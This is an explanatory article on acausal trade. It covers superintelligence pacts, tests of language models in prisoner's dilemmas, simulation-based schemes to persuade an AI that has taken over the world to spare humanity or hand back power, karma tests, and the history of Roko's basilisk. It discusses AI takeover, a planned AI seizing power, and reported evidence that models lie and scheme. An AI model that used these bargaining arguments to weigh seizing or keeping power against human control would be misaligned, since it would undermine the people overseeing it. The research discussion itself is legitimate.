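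Distant agents also know nothing about any particular trading partner, only who is statistically likely to exist. Armstrong explains in a post on unusual agents, also part of *Acausal trade*, that an agent with rare values cannot tell the others it exists, so nobody makes anything for it. Its refusal to contribute would not change their expectations either, so it has little reason to take part. If every agent is unusual enough, there may be no trade at all.

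Doubt about whether the other side exists reduces the gain from trade more than proportionally, an effect Armstrong calls "double decrease". Suppose each of two agents loses x²/2 by giving the other x units. If both certainly exist, each gives 1 unit, loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a gain of 1/2. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, each does best to give only q units, losing q²/2. The expected return is q × q, so the expected gain is q²/2. At q = 1/2 the gain is 1/8, a quarter of what it is when both certainly exist.

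Treutlein found a similar effect when agents are unsure about each other's values. Suppose there are two kinds of civilisation, and what each achieves for a goal is the square root of the resources it devotes to it. The best symmetrical deal then depends on how likely each thinks a distant civilisation is to be of the other kind.

| Chance that a distant civilisation is of the other kind | Share of resources given to the other goal | Gain compared with no trade |
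|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gains shrink more slowly if achievement grows with the logarithm of resources. Armstrong also allows that there may be enough potential traders for a lot of trade to happen despite these obstacles, although it would all depend on guesses about agents nobody has met.

### A pact of all superintelligences

Alexander's essay reaches a much grander conclusion. He argues roughly as follows:

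1. Every logically consistent mathematical structure exists as a universe, and simpler ones exist to a greater degree. (The physicist Max Tegmark proposed this kind of multiverse.)
2. In each universe, life arises and eventually creates a superintelligence that takes control.
3. These superintelligences model the simplest universes and work out which other superintelligences exist.
4. A value handshake is more efficient than many separate trades, so they all adopt a set of values based on the average of everyone's.
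5. Strong members give extra weight to the values of weak ones, for the same reason that an agent pays in counterfactual mugging. They might have been the weak ones.
6. The pact then maximises the total utility of everyone willing to join, which is what utilitarians mean by the moral law.

The resulting entity resembles God in that it spans all universes, observes everything and takes an interest in how mortals behave. Alexander thinks it would care about mortals partly because some of its members would have inherited altruistic values from their creators. He published the essay on April Fools' Day, noting that atheists who speculate about God on that date can say they were joking. He also suspected that the truth would be more complicated.

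The fourth step depends on Alexander's claim that joining is always better than staying out, even for a selfish superintelligence. In the example with two civilisations, each does best by staying out while the other compromises, which yields 18 instead of 12. Joining is better only if it makes the other sufficiently more likely to join. Members might simulate outsiders and refuse to help those who give nothing, but they would then need to model particular agents in detail while those agents modelled them. Superintelligences with opposed goals, or with no interest in other universes, might still gain nothing by joining.

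To test the fifth step, suppose one superintelligence has nine times the resources of the other. The stronger one can make either 90 units for itself, or 36 for itself and 72 for the other. The weaker one can make either 10 for itself, or 4 for itself and 8 for the other.

| | Strong | Weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pact** | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| **Both compromise** | 44 | 76 | 60 |

An agent that did not yet know which agent it would be should prefer the pact. The strong agent does know, and it would lose 46 units by agreeing. Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, compares such an agreement to insurance that always arrives too late. An agent that expects a counterfactual mugging can profit from committing in advance to pay, but no agent can commit to anything before it exists. The strong agent has its own values and resources from its first moment, so agreeing to the pact would only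 leave it with less of what it wants.

An updateless agent might join anyway, because it asks which policy would have looked best from behind a veil of ignorance. Armstrong argues that an agent that didn't already reason this way would never profit from starting to, though he allows exceptions. For example, the agent might be unsure whether it is itself a simulation taking part in negotiations before the real agent exists. Or the universes in which it is weak might be real and it might care about them, which would give it a reason to make an ordinary acausal trade.

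Alexander's multiverse may well contain universes where the positions of the strong and the weak are reversed. Strong agents in those universes could repay another strong agent's generosity by promoting its values. But this gives the strong no reason to promote values whose holders are weak almost everywhere.

According to the sixth step, the result is moral because it adds up everyone's utility. But the members of the pact are mainly superintelligences, and the sum depends on what they want. If most of them want something like paperclips, they will make a lot of paperclips. Many non-utilitarians would also deny that maximizing total utility is the right goal, even if everyone's utility counted equally.

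### Norms instead of deals

Andrew Critch thinks that stories about simulations and one-to-one deals give the wrong picture of acausal trade. In his view, arguments and proofs take much less computation than nested simulations because they can deal with an endless regress in a few lines. He points to Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm. If a formal system can prove that x holds as long as "if x is provable, then x is true" is provable, then the system can also prove x itself. The derivation takes only six lines.

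Critch also thinks looking for individual trading partners is inefficient. A civilisation could instead work out what most others would value and produce that, so that many of them would reward it at once. It could also help decide which norms the others adopt, for instance by refusing certain kinds of trade. Critch calls the result "acausal normalcy" because he expects the norms to resemble ordinary human ones. He thinks moral philosophers already do something like this when they ask what all reflective beings could agree to.

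Critch's main candidates are norms about respecting boundaries such as skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. "Ask before you enter my home" seems more fundamental than "copy this season's fashions", and beings with very different lives could arrive at it independently. On a cosmic scale, the same norm would require aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically, so he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

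Critch also claims that acausal trade contains no powerful information hazards (information whose spread may cause harm) that survive clear and careful reasoning. He had heard that thinking about the subject had harmed some people's mental health, and he blamed others' presentations of it, which gave too much attention to the worst possible trades.

Wei Dai asked why the outcome should be a set of norms, when civilisations might instead work out their ultimate values and merge them, as in Alexander's pact. Dai added that if most civilisations lose control of their AIs, those AIs may make up most of the acausal economy, which would make its norms even harder to predict.

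Critch replied that merging is risky and itself requires norms. The parties must choose between adding their goals and multiplying them, which can lead to different results. They must also guard against a partner that exaggerates its preferences to gain influence. These are good reasons to expect some rules about merging, but they do not show that the rules would protect beings too weak to take part.

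Other readers pressed that point. One asked why aliens would seek our consent when humans have so little to offer the acausal economy. Another argued that people on Earth respect boundaries mainly because victims can retaliate, which humans could not do against far more powerful AIs. The same reader doubted that useful general patterns exist and thought that trading with arbitrary partners would require perfectly accurate simulations after all.

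Payor's lemma does not settle this dispute because it works for any statement x, so agents could use it to support a harmful norm as easily as a kind one. The case for kind norms therefore rests on Critch's argument about boundaries, which is plausible but informal. The claim about information hazards is also his unproved judgement. One commenter asked whether he had consulted other researchers before publishing it, since he might be wrong about the risks of open discussion.

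### How language models decide

Researchers cannot yet observe how distant superintelligences make decisions, but they have tested which decision theory language models favour. Oesterheld and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory (EDT), and Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same trend, as Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues report in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026).

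Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after telling them how similar their partner was, from 0% to 100%. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100%, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating at higher levels. The older GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

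The models that cooperated seem to have done so mostly out of self-interest. Their written reasoning often mentioned their own payoffs but rarely the common good, and superrational arguments became more common as similarity rose. Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning by assuming that a player who considers changing its strategy expects its partner to make the same change with probability b. If the two civilisations reasoned this way, they could sustain a mutual compromise only when b was at least 75%, which matches the earlier threshold.

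The models' behaviour also depended on things that should not have mattered. Some cooperated when they learned only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable, and the Gemini and Claude models responded even to scores based on random noise. Some cooperated less when the researchers described the same information in terms of differences. Cooperation was much harder in a game with more than two players, although ECL relies on enormous numbers of players.

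## Could humans bargain for survival by promising to run simulations?

Humans who had just lost control of the world to an AI would have nothing to offer it. But humans elsewhere, or in a version of history that went better, might have enough resources to reward the AI for sparing the losers. Several writers have suggested promising that reward in advance. Their plans rely on simulations, because an AI that has just seized power cannot be sure it is not in one.

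### Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson made the earliest known proposal of this kind in 2007, on the SL4 mailing list. He imagined two possible futures. In one, people build a friendly AI in 2040. In the other, they accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places, and it is about to turn the whole Earth into computers to do so.

Nelson suggested making a public promise that the rogue AI would later find on the internet. If the friendly AI arrived, Nelson would ask it to create a copy of the rogue AI, with the beliefs and observations the original would have had. He would switch the copy off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it chose to become friendly.

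A real rogue AI that read the promise couldn't rule out being the copy. Suppose it is 99% likely to finish the calculation if it destroys a real Earth, and 98% likely if it spares the Earth, real or simulated. If s is the chance that it is the copy, attacking gives it a 0.99 × (1 − s) chance of finishing, so sparing the Earth is better if s is above about 1%.

A critic on LessWrong pointed out that, before looking at the outside world, the AI could rewrite itself so that it didn't understand such threats. An accurate copy would then ignore the promise too. Another user replied that this wouldn't help if people intended to keep the promise regardless, because an AI that had rewritten itself would still lose whenever it was the copy. The two sides would be in a commitment race.

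Nelson thought the plan would probably fail but might still be worth trying. His *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists many possible problems. For example, people might never bother to run the simulations, or a simulated AI might escape and cause a catastrophe. The AI might also be unable to take the idea seriously, just as people hear that they may be living in a simulation and carry on as before.

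### Anthropic capture

Nick Bostrom discussed a more general version in his book *Superintelligence*, calling it "anthropic capture". An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation tries to do whatever the simulators would reward, even if no simulators exist. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, lists this among the ways to control an AI without changing its goals. The idea reverses Armstrong's story of the boxed AI, because here the AI wonders whether it is a copy.

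Bostrom argued that the effect depends on what the AI wants. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can make far more of them in the real world than in a simulation, so it may act as if its world were real even if it thinks this is unlikely. An AI that wants only forty-five virtual paperclips could get them all inside a simulation, so its beliefs about possible simulators could decide what it does.

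### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tried to make the idea work on paperclip makers too, by asking them for very little. The scheme has five steps:

1. Humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, and gains control of a large part of the universe.
2. It spends a small share of its resources on simulating many societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool a young AI that is just clever enough to take over a planet. If computers can't manage this, people could use real planets with fake stars in the sky.
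3. In some of these simulations, an unaligned AI takes over, and the simulators watch what it does.
4. The AI passes the test if it stops other dangerous AIs from appearing, leaves humans alone, and rewrites its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes much more intelligent or starts testing whether its world is real.
5. If the AI passes, the simulators reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it fails, they stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

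An AI that takes over the real Earth faces the same choice without knowing that its world is real. Once it has rewritten its code, it can conquer the rest of the universe, so it gives up only one planet by sparing humanity. Even an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) could accept this deal, because if it is simulated, its choice causes the reward.

Let s be the AI's estimate of the chance that it is in one of these simulations, and suppose that otherwise its world is real. Sparing humanity gains it 10 planets with probability s and loses it one planet with probability 1 − s. This is worthwhile if 10s > 1 − s, so s must be above 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi would give the AI up to 10 more planets for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants didn't mind, which lowers the threshold to 1/21. If humans demanded 1,000 planets in return for 10, the AI would agree only if it were more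 than 99% sure that it was simulated.

The AI's estimate of s would depend on how often civilisations like ours succeed. If half of them do, and each of those runs two simulations, there are two simulated takeovers for every real one, so s is 2/3. If only one civilisation in a thousand succeeds, each successful one would have to run about 100 simulations for s to reach 1/11.

Sparing the Earth might also slow the AI's expansion into space, and it could lose far more than one planet as a result. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources within reach, and thinks enough people would agree to give up a ten-millionth. That is again ten times the AI's loss, so the threshold would still be 1/11.

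Despite the post's title, Matolcsi says the scheme contains no clever trick. It is a form of acausal trade in which humans in worlds that succeed would give up resources to help humans in worlds that fail.

### AIs with limited goals

An AI that wants only to survive, or to complete some limited task, gains little from an extra planet. Matolcsi would ask such an AI to do much more than spare humans. It would have to hand over power to a new AI aligned with humanity, after building protection for itself into the new AI. If a simulated AI did this, the simulators would guarantee its survival. If it spared humans but kept power, it would have a 50% chance of survival, and if it attacked them, at most a 25% chance.

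Suppose that in the real world an AI is certain to survive if it keeps power and has a 99% chance of surviving if it hands power over. The table shows its prospects if it thinks there is a 10% chance that it is simulated.

| | Survival if simulated | Survival if real | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks humans** | 25% | 100% | 92.5% |
| **Spares them and keeps power** | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| **Hands over power** | 100% | 99% | 99.1% |

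With these figures, handing over power is the best choice whenever s is above about 2%. A paperclip maker would refuse, because it would be giving up a universe for a few planets.

These rewards could tempt an AI to seize power just to earn them by giving that power back. Matolcsi would therefore give at least as large a reward to any AI that could have schemed against its developers but instead let them align it.

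An AI that cares only about survival could instead conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and guarantee the survival of every copy. Nelson had mentioned a similar possibility in 2007. Matolcsi didn't know whether an AI would prefer this to handing over power, but thought it would still spare the Earth because doing so takes so few resources.

One commenter argued that a paperclip maker could defend itself in the same way. Suppose that one civilisation in 100 keeps control of its AI and runs 1,000 simulations, while the other 99 lose to AIs that run 1,000 each. Then only about 1% of young AIs are in simulations run by humans. But a copy in an AI's own simulation gains and loses nothing by sparing humans, so a paperclip maker can ignore those cases when it decides. If all the young AIs spare humanity, they give up 99 real planets and gain 10,000.

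### Would there be anyone to pay?

Soares had already rejected hopes of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. The post replied to people who expected AIs that follow theories such as FDT to be generous, perhaps leaving humanity a few stars. Much of it criticises plans that Matolcsi also rejects, such as fooling a superintelligence with today's technology, rewarding it with part of the universe it hands over to us, or threatening its copies with torture.

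Soares also saw no reason to think that simulators would reward an AI for being kind to humans. Matolcsi replied that an AI about to take over the Earth would wonder who might want to simulate that moment, and that the descendants of successful humans are obvious candidates. He published the scheme partly so that such an AI could read it and see that some humans really wanted to carry it out.

In the comments on his post, Soares raised a more difficult problem, which relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. A 20% chance that humanity survives doesn't mean that it survives in 20% of the branches that start from today. We may be uncertain about something that is the same in every branch, such as how hard it is to align an AI. If alignment is too hard for us, we die in almost all branches.

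Soares gave the example of a humanity that survives only if 75 even-odds quantum events all go its way, which would happen in about one branch in 4 × 10²². There may be about 10²² stars within reach, so if the survivors gave them all away, each doomed branch would get about a quarter of a star.

Matolcsi doubted that the chance was so small. He also argued that the survivors could come from a branch that split off 200 years ago rather than today, or from another civilisation similar to ours. If one such civilisation in a million succeeds, it has to give up about a million planets in total, a tiny part of what it could own.

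Soares answered that this involves a trade-off. People in branches that split off recently would care most about us, but hardly any of them would survive. Branches that split off earlier would have more survivors, but those survivors would have many other doomed civilisations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

Matolcsi and another commenter replied that if the odds were so bad, Soares would do more good by buying mosquito nets than by working on AI safety. Quantum events influence who is born and who falls ill. If one researcher's work reduces the risk by even 1 in 10 billion, the few coincidences that decided whether that researcher was born must matter far more than Soares's figure allows. Soares said that the figure marked the point at which survivors would no longer have enough stars to give one for each doomed branch, and was not meant as an estimate for people alive in 2024.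 He thought the odds were clearly worse than that for people who could already hear an AI's factories approaching. He agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could start 50 years ago, but guessed that it would take more to save us now.

### Would they know whom to pay?

Even wealthy survivors might not know what to offer. Soares pointed out that unaligned AIs might want different things, such as paperclips or giant gold obelisks. The survivors would have trouble working out which AI had killed their counterparts.

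Matolcsi thought simulations avoided this problem and gave an example with two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants corkscrews. Each knows that one of them is in a simulation, and that the simulated AI will receive 10 real planets if it gives up a simulated planet. Neither can tell which it is, so both give up a planet, and the simulators influence the real AI without knowing what it wants.

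Soares replied that a real AI might have good reason to think it was real. An enormous number of AIs are plausible, but only a few actually arise, and the simulators cannot tell which. If there are 2ᴺ plausible candidates, any particular one is very unlikely to be among those they simulate. He compared the simulators' task to looking at gas that has spread through a box and working out exactly where each particle started. Matolcsi answered that the AI doesn't know which AIs really arise either, so the details of its world are as surprising if that world is real as if it is simulated.

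They began to arrange a bet, with independent judges, but Soares conceded the point before they had agreed on the terms. He accepted that the simulators could wait until nearby aliens were about to launch an unaligned AI, and use that as their sample. Another commenter still thought the original objection was sound.

### Would they keep the promise?

Soares also guessed that the survivors would prefer to spend their resources on themselves, because one large universe might be more than twice as enjoyable as two small ones. Matolcsi accepted that the trade is bad for people who just want as much happiness as possible, since it gives away more planets than it saves. But he thought other people would give up resources to save families like their own, and that not everyone would have to contribute. He also criticised Soares and Yudkowsky for warning people that AI would kill their children, if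 the two men would not promise even a billionth of humanity's future resources to make this less likely.

Several commenters doubted that a promise made today could bind anyone in the distant future. One compared it to a child's vow to spend all their adult income on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult probably would keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their income that way. The commenter was not convinced, because people today care less about each additional dollar as they get richer, whereas future utilitarians might value every planet equally.

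However, the promise doesn't have to be certain to be kept. In the example where half of all civilisations succeed and run two simulations each, s falls from 2/3 to 1/2 if only half of the successful ones keep their word.

Future negotiations could also reduce the reward. *believable promises* asks how a paperclip maker could trust a coalition of AIs that might later have to make deals with other rogue AIs. If those deals cut the paperclip maker's reward from 10 planets to half a planet, it would need to be at least 67% sure that it was simulated for sparing the Earth to be worthwhile.

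Other commenters proposed a kind of insurance, in which humans and aliens who keep control of their AIs rescue those who don't. If each surviving civilisation spent a millionth of its resources on this, one in a thousand survived, and the AIs discounted the offer a thousandfold because it is so remote, the average doomed civilisation would receive a trillionth of a universe, which is still a great deal.

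Soares expected the members of such a scheme to fail together, because if alignment is too hard for humans, it is probably too hard for similar civilisations too. He thought an AI was more likely to sell records of human minds to aliens, who might treat those minds kindly or do something very strange with them. After discussing this privately with Matolcsi, he accepted that aliens acting on an agreement might make up more than a tiny share of the buyers.

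### Why call it an offer?

Many LessWrong writers think an AI should ignore threats, and an AI that does so might ignore these simulations too. Matolcsi regards the scheme as an offer because most AIs would be better off with it than without it. A paperclip maker that refuses the deal is no worse off than if nobody ran simulations, and one that accepts can gain 10 planets. Matolcsi wants even uncooperative AIs to benefit from having existed, partly on moral grounds and partly so that other AIs won't see the scheme as a threat.

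Soares disagreed in the case of an AI that cares about the average experience of all its copies. Suppose it would certainly survive in the real world, but humans add nine simulated copies, and each copy that refuses to cooperate has a 25% chance of survival. If all ten refuse, their average chance of survival falls from 100% to 32.5%. The AI would be better off if nobody had made the offer, and humans would have no reason to make it if they expected a refusal. So whether the scheme is a threat depends on what the AI values. It looks most like one when the AI has limited goals, which is also when Matolcsi hopes to ask for the most.

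The scheme could also harm the simulated humans, who might suffer during a takeover. Matolcsi would prefer them to be unconscious or played by willing actors. If neither is possible, he thinks the simulators should give them an afterlife so good that they are glad to have existed. The simulated AI may have to be conscious, because otherwise a conscious AI in the real world could tell that it was not in a simulation.

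### What would unknown simulators want?

The calculation so far applies only if all the simulators who matter want the AI to spare humans. Others might want the opposite, just as some possible AIs might punish people for helping Roko's basilisk. Suppose the AI assigns a 20% chance to being simulated by those who give it 10 planets for sparing humans, a 15% chance to being simulated by those who give it 10 planets for killing them, and a 65% chance to being in the real world. Compared with killing humans, sparing them gains the AI an average of 0.5 planets from the simulators but loses it 0.65 in the real world. The AI therefore kills them, even though 20% is well above the 1/11 threshold.

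Matolcsi accepts that the AI might become hopelessly uncertain about its simulators, but he thinks this is unlikely because few others would be as interested in the Earth as successful humans would be. He also concedes that an AI open to this kind of reasoning might later make foolish deals with other simulators, but he hopes it will have made its deal with humans first.

Some writers have tried to influence an AI's beliefs about its simulators more directly. *Message to Any Future AI*, which builds on Nelson's idea, is addressed to AIs and argues that they are probably inside several layers of simulation that test how kindly they treat humans. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) responds to evidence that advanced models lie and scheme by proposing "Simulation Theology", a worldview designed for AIs.

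Such a belief may not last if it depends on deception. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a clever AI would easily notice when it had left an artificial environment. It accepts that a superintelligence might worry a little about being in a larger simulation run by more advanced beings, but says this worry has little to do with whether humans had first put it in one of their own. Matolcsi's scheme relies on the larger kind, so the AI's ability to see through present-day tests doesn't refute the scheme.

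### Karma tests

A 2025 proposal responds to Soares's argument that humanity may be doomed in almost every branch. If mathematics and logic showed that unaligned AIs nearly always win, an AI could conclude that there were no successful humans to reward it. Under the proposal, simulators would therefore edit an AI's thoughts and observations so that it reached false conclusions about which kinds of agent end up ruling the universe. The AI might believe that it had absolute power and that nobody could ever challenge it. The simulators would then run a "karma test", giving the AI more resources in the real world if it treated weaker agents kindly than if it treated them harshly.

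An AI that knew about such tests could never be completely sure of its power, however strong the proof seemed. The simulators would not punish a failure too severely, because they might be taking a karma test themselves. Matolcsi had suggested a milder version of the test in 2024, in which simulators would make an AI underestimate humanity's chances, though he was unsure whether tampering with its mind was ethical.

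In a 2025 discussion of karma tests, Matolcsi asked how the AI would know whom to be kind to, since the simulators might care about humans, octopuses or even rocks. The proposer answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since a universe with 10²² stars has room for them. Matolcsi replied that there might not be enough room if "agents" included everything that could count as one, or beings that did not yet exist. An AI that doubted logic would also have little basis for guessing what its simulators wanted. He thought such trades might be worth attempting eventually, but that AIs should begin with branches of history close to their own, where they are more likely to work out what the other side wants.

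## How did the rationalist community and outsiders receive these ideas?

Yudkowsky replied to Roko on 24 July 2010, the day after the post appeared. He called Roko an idiot and wrote part of his comment in capital letters. According to an account on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, he argued that superintelligences would have a motive to carry out blackmail only against people who thought about them in sufficient detail. He said he removed the post because it could give people nightmares and might give distant superintelligences that motive. He doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them that way knew the necessary detail, and he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

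Within hours he deleted the post and the discussion under it. RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience and fringe beliefs, preserves his notice in its article *Roko's basilisk*. He wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers" and that this would justify removing it even if the argument was wrong. He also banned the topic from the site. Roko deleted his own posts and comments and left. He returned briefly a few months later and said he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas.

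Yudkowsky thought the danger was remote but wrote as if it were urgent. People who later read his comment without the surrounding discussion could easily conclude that he believed Roko's argument.

### Yudkowsky's later explanation

In 2014 Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He was shocked that Roko, who seemed to believe his idea would cause future AIs to torture people who thought of it, had then published it. Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko's own scenario might be right. He was worried about similar ideas, because someone might find a version that worked. Since reading about them did nobody any good, he saw no reason to leave the post up.

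He compared the case to David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT", in which vandals spray-paint a mind-destroying image on walls and the heroes try to remove it. The name "basilisk" also comes from that story, whose resemblance to Roko's post a commenter had noticed. LessWrong users called the post "the Forbidden Post" for some months, and the name "Roko's basilisk" first appeared in early 2011.

Some LessWrong users complained that Yudkowsky's reasons had changed, from stopping superintelligences to protecting anxious readers. The complaint is only partly fair, since he gave both reasons in 2010. But he did not say then that Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, and in 2014 he admitted the omission was a mistake. Nobody else can check what he was thinking at the time, although the doubts he expressed in 2010 fit his later account.

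### The ban as a way of handling an information hazard

The ban lasted until October 2015. Moderators occasionally deleted comments in old threads, leaving pages of "comment deleted" notices, while users wrote cryptic posts that avoided naming the subject. One user protested by threatening to increase the risk of a global catastrophe very slightly each time he saw a post censored. He planned to do this by emailing right-wing bloggers in the hope of getting harmful regulation passed. Yudkowsky did not give in, which was consistent with his views on blackmail.

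The ban made the basilisk far better known, an example of the Streisand effect. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's entry on LessWrong. The passage grew into a separate article, which was the main source on the affair for several years. In November 2014, a user in the LessWrong discussion *xkcd on the AI box experiment* searched Google for the basilisk and found RationalWiki's article listed first, with nothing by Yudkowsky or the LessWrong community on the first page of results.

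In arguing for deleting the post, Yudkowsky compared reading it with not reading it but left out the effects of the deletion itself. The ban was meant partly to protect anxious readers, but it made people curious and removed a source of reassurance, because the deleted threads were generally full of counterarguments, according to *Roko's basilisk*. With the threads gone, some distressed LessWrong readers wrote for help to RationalWiki's editors, who were critics of the site. The editors say this is why they created the article.

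Yudkowsky could have removed the post quietly, or left it up with a calm rebuttal. He objected to rebuttals because explaining why a dangerous idea fails may show someone how to repair it. He therefore thought experts should never discuss such ideas in public. But scolding Roko publicly also broke that rule, since readers could infer that there might be something to find. The Alignment Forum account quotes a paper on information hazards that recommends, in many cases, acting as though the hazard did not exist.

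The affair is weak evidence about censorship in general, because nobody hears about the cases where it works. One LessWrong commenter cited a bot that removed every post about Tesla from Reddit's technology section for more than a year before anyone noticed.

### How many people believed in the basilisk?

RationalWiki's first passage on the subject described LessWrong's members as people who deleted an idea too horrible to know, and added, "Yes they really do believe that." Its later, more careful article says that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorses the basilisk, but that some people on the site take it quite seriously and the site promotes almost all of its premises.

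In July 2014 the journalist David Auerbach wrote about the affair in *Slate*. The headline called the basilisk the most terrifying thought experiment of all time, and the subtitle was about why "techno-futurists" were so freaked out by it. In the article itself, Auerbach claimed only that "at least some" LessWrong members accepted the premises, and he correctly reported that Yudkowsky considered the idea dangerous but did not believe the basilisk would exist. Many LessWrong users resented the article, in which Auerbach quoted a friend saying that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

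Those who thought LessWrong took the basilisk seriously could point to several things besides the ban:

- Roko reported that one person at the Singularity Institute had had nightmares about the idea.
- According to RationalWiki, some commenters on the original post complained that reading it had made them likelier targets.
- Some users tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives, so that no future AI could reconstruct them.
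- In 2013 Michael Anissimov, the institute's former advocacy director, said people were foolish not to take the idea seriously.
- In a 2016 survey of the community, about a fifth of those who answered reported some anxiety about it.

This is good evidence that some people were worried. It doesn't show that many accepted the argument, since people can be anxious about an idea they consider silly. The claims of distress also grew as others repeated them. Roko mentioned one person with nightmares, and Yudkowsky's notice mentioned "at least some readers". A later *Slate* article, quoted in the critical essay *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, said Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown.

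LessWrong members replied that most people had rejected the argument from the start. RationalWiki's description of the deleted threads supports this. Gwern, a prominent contributor, said that only a few users seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders were so sure who these users were without knowing any of them. Another user guessed that perhaps fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, while a larger number avoided the subject in case Yudkowsky was right to be worried.

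These were impressions, and members had an interest in playing the matter down. But nobody on the other side counted believers either, and the ban made it hard to do so. Probably very few people believed the argument and a larger group was uneasy about it, partly because of how Yudkowsky had reacted.

### The quarrel over publicity

In June 2014, a month before the *Slate* article, someone shared RationalWiki's account on the community site MetaFilter under the title *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). It said that Yudkowsky thought the basilisk wouldn't work but refused to explain why. He gave his fullest public explanation that August.

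In November the webcomic *xkcd* published a strip about an AI that wants to stay in its box. The strip's hover text made fun of people who worry about the basilisk. Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long attack on RationalWiki, which the comic hadn't mentioned. Moderators removed his comment and later restored an edited version.

Many LessWrong users thought Yudkowsky was making things worse. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one suggested he say that he had overreacted, that everyone else had overreacted to that, and that he had written many more sensible things since. Another drafted a short statement for people who knew nothing about decision theory, pointing out that there is serious research behind the basilisk, just as there is quantum mechanics behind Schrödinger's cat. A third proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for Yudkowsky's institute.

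The same discussion contains evidence of how much authority Yudkowsky had. One user said he had idolised Yudkowsky to an unhealthy degree and was grateful that the affair had helped him see Yudkowsky was human, though he still trusted Yudkowsky's judgement far more than his own. Another user reported that Yudkowsky had banned several people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning after they took part in threads about the *Slate* article. Yudkowsky answered that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, and that people mocking the basilisk were one legitimate target among several.

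### Musk, Grimes and popular culture

In 2015 the musician Grimes included a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". The character was doomed to be tortured forever by an AI, but was also a little like Marie Antoinette. Three years later the entrepreneur Elon Musk thought of the same pun on Roko's basilisk, looked it up and found that Grimes had already used it. He contacted her, and they attended the Met Gala as a couple in May 2018. The Conversation joked that if we are already living in the AI's simulation, the romance could be its way of deterring people from obstructing it.

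Fiction writers also took up the idea. In the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, a programmer agrees to work on an AI so that it won't punish him later. The webcomic *Questionable Content* has a character named Roko Basilisk. Andrew Hickey, a former LessWrong participant, wrote a murder mystery set at a conference whose organisers fear "the Basilisk".

The ban added to the basilisk's appeal. IFLScience, a popular science site, advertised it as a banned thought experiment that people might regret reading about. In 2020, the blog post *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* described it as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, or technology enthusiasts in general, but said it wasn't clear how seriously anyone had taken it.

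### Singler's study of implicit religion

Beth Singler's 2018 article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* connects the basilisk with older religious arguments and with expectations of the Singularity, which many people imagine as a being with its own intentions. Singler finds these connections significant because many people regard AI research as secular. The rationalist community also says it wants to perfect human reasoning, which it contrasts with religion. Singler considers the return of religious themes in such a community relevant to the study of religion today.

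RationalWiki makes a similar comparison less politely, advising readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". The resemblance is real, but it doesn't depend on faith in the basilisk, since an argument can have the same structure as Pascal's wager even if nearly everyone who hears it rejects it. Singler's reading is more convincing as an account of how people imagine superintelligence than as evidence of what LessWrong's members believed.

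### A symbol for the AI industry

The basilisk returned to the news in 2025 with reports about the Zizians, a radical offshoot of the rationalist community. Journalists have since used it to describe the people who build AI.

In September 2026 an essay in Defector discussed warnings by two Anthropic engineers that AI could kill everyone. One had resigned, but the essay argued that most people who make such predictions keep building the technology because they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and discuss only how to build it. It called this "the basic trick of Roko's Basilisk", because the thought experiment presents a fixed future to which people should adapt.

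This criticism doesn't require AI developers to believe in the basilisk, or even to have heard of it. It fits the popular version, in which the sensible response to a future AI is to help build it, but fits Roko's version badly, since he concluded that people should refuse to build that kind of AI.

HeadTopics' *Basilisco de Roku*, a Spanish-language article from late 2026, presents the basilisk as a way to understand what AI leaders believe. It then lists nine outlooks that divide them, including the wish to develop AI as fast as possible and the fear that it will cause human extinction. People who disagree this much can hardly share a single set of beliefs, though they may all assume that a superintelligence would be enormously powerful. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* makes the narrower claim that the story shows what powers rationalists attribute to superintelligence,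 while acknowledging that some people who fear AI reject every version of the basilisk.

### A registry that asks for donations

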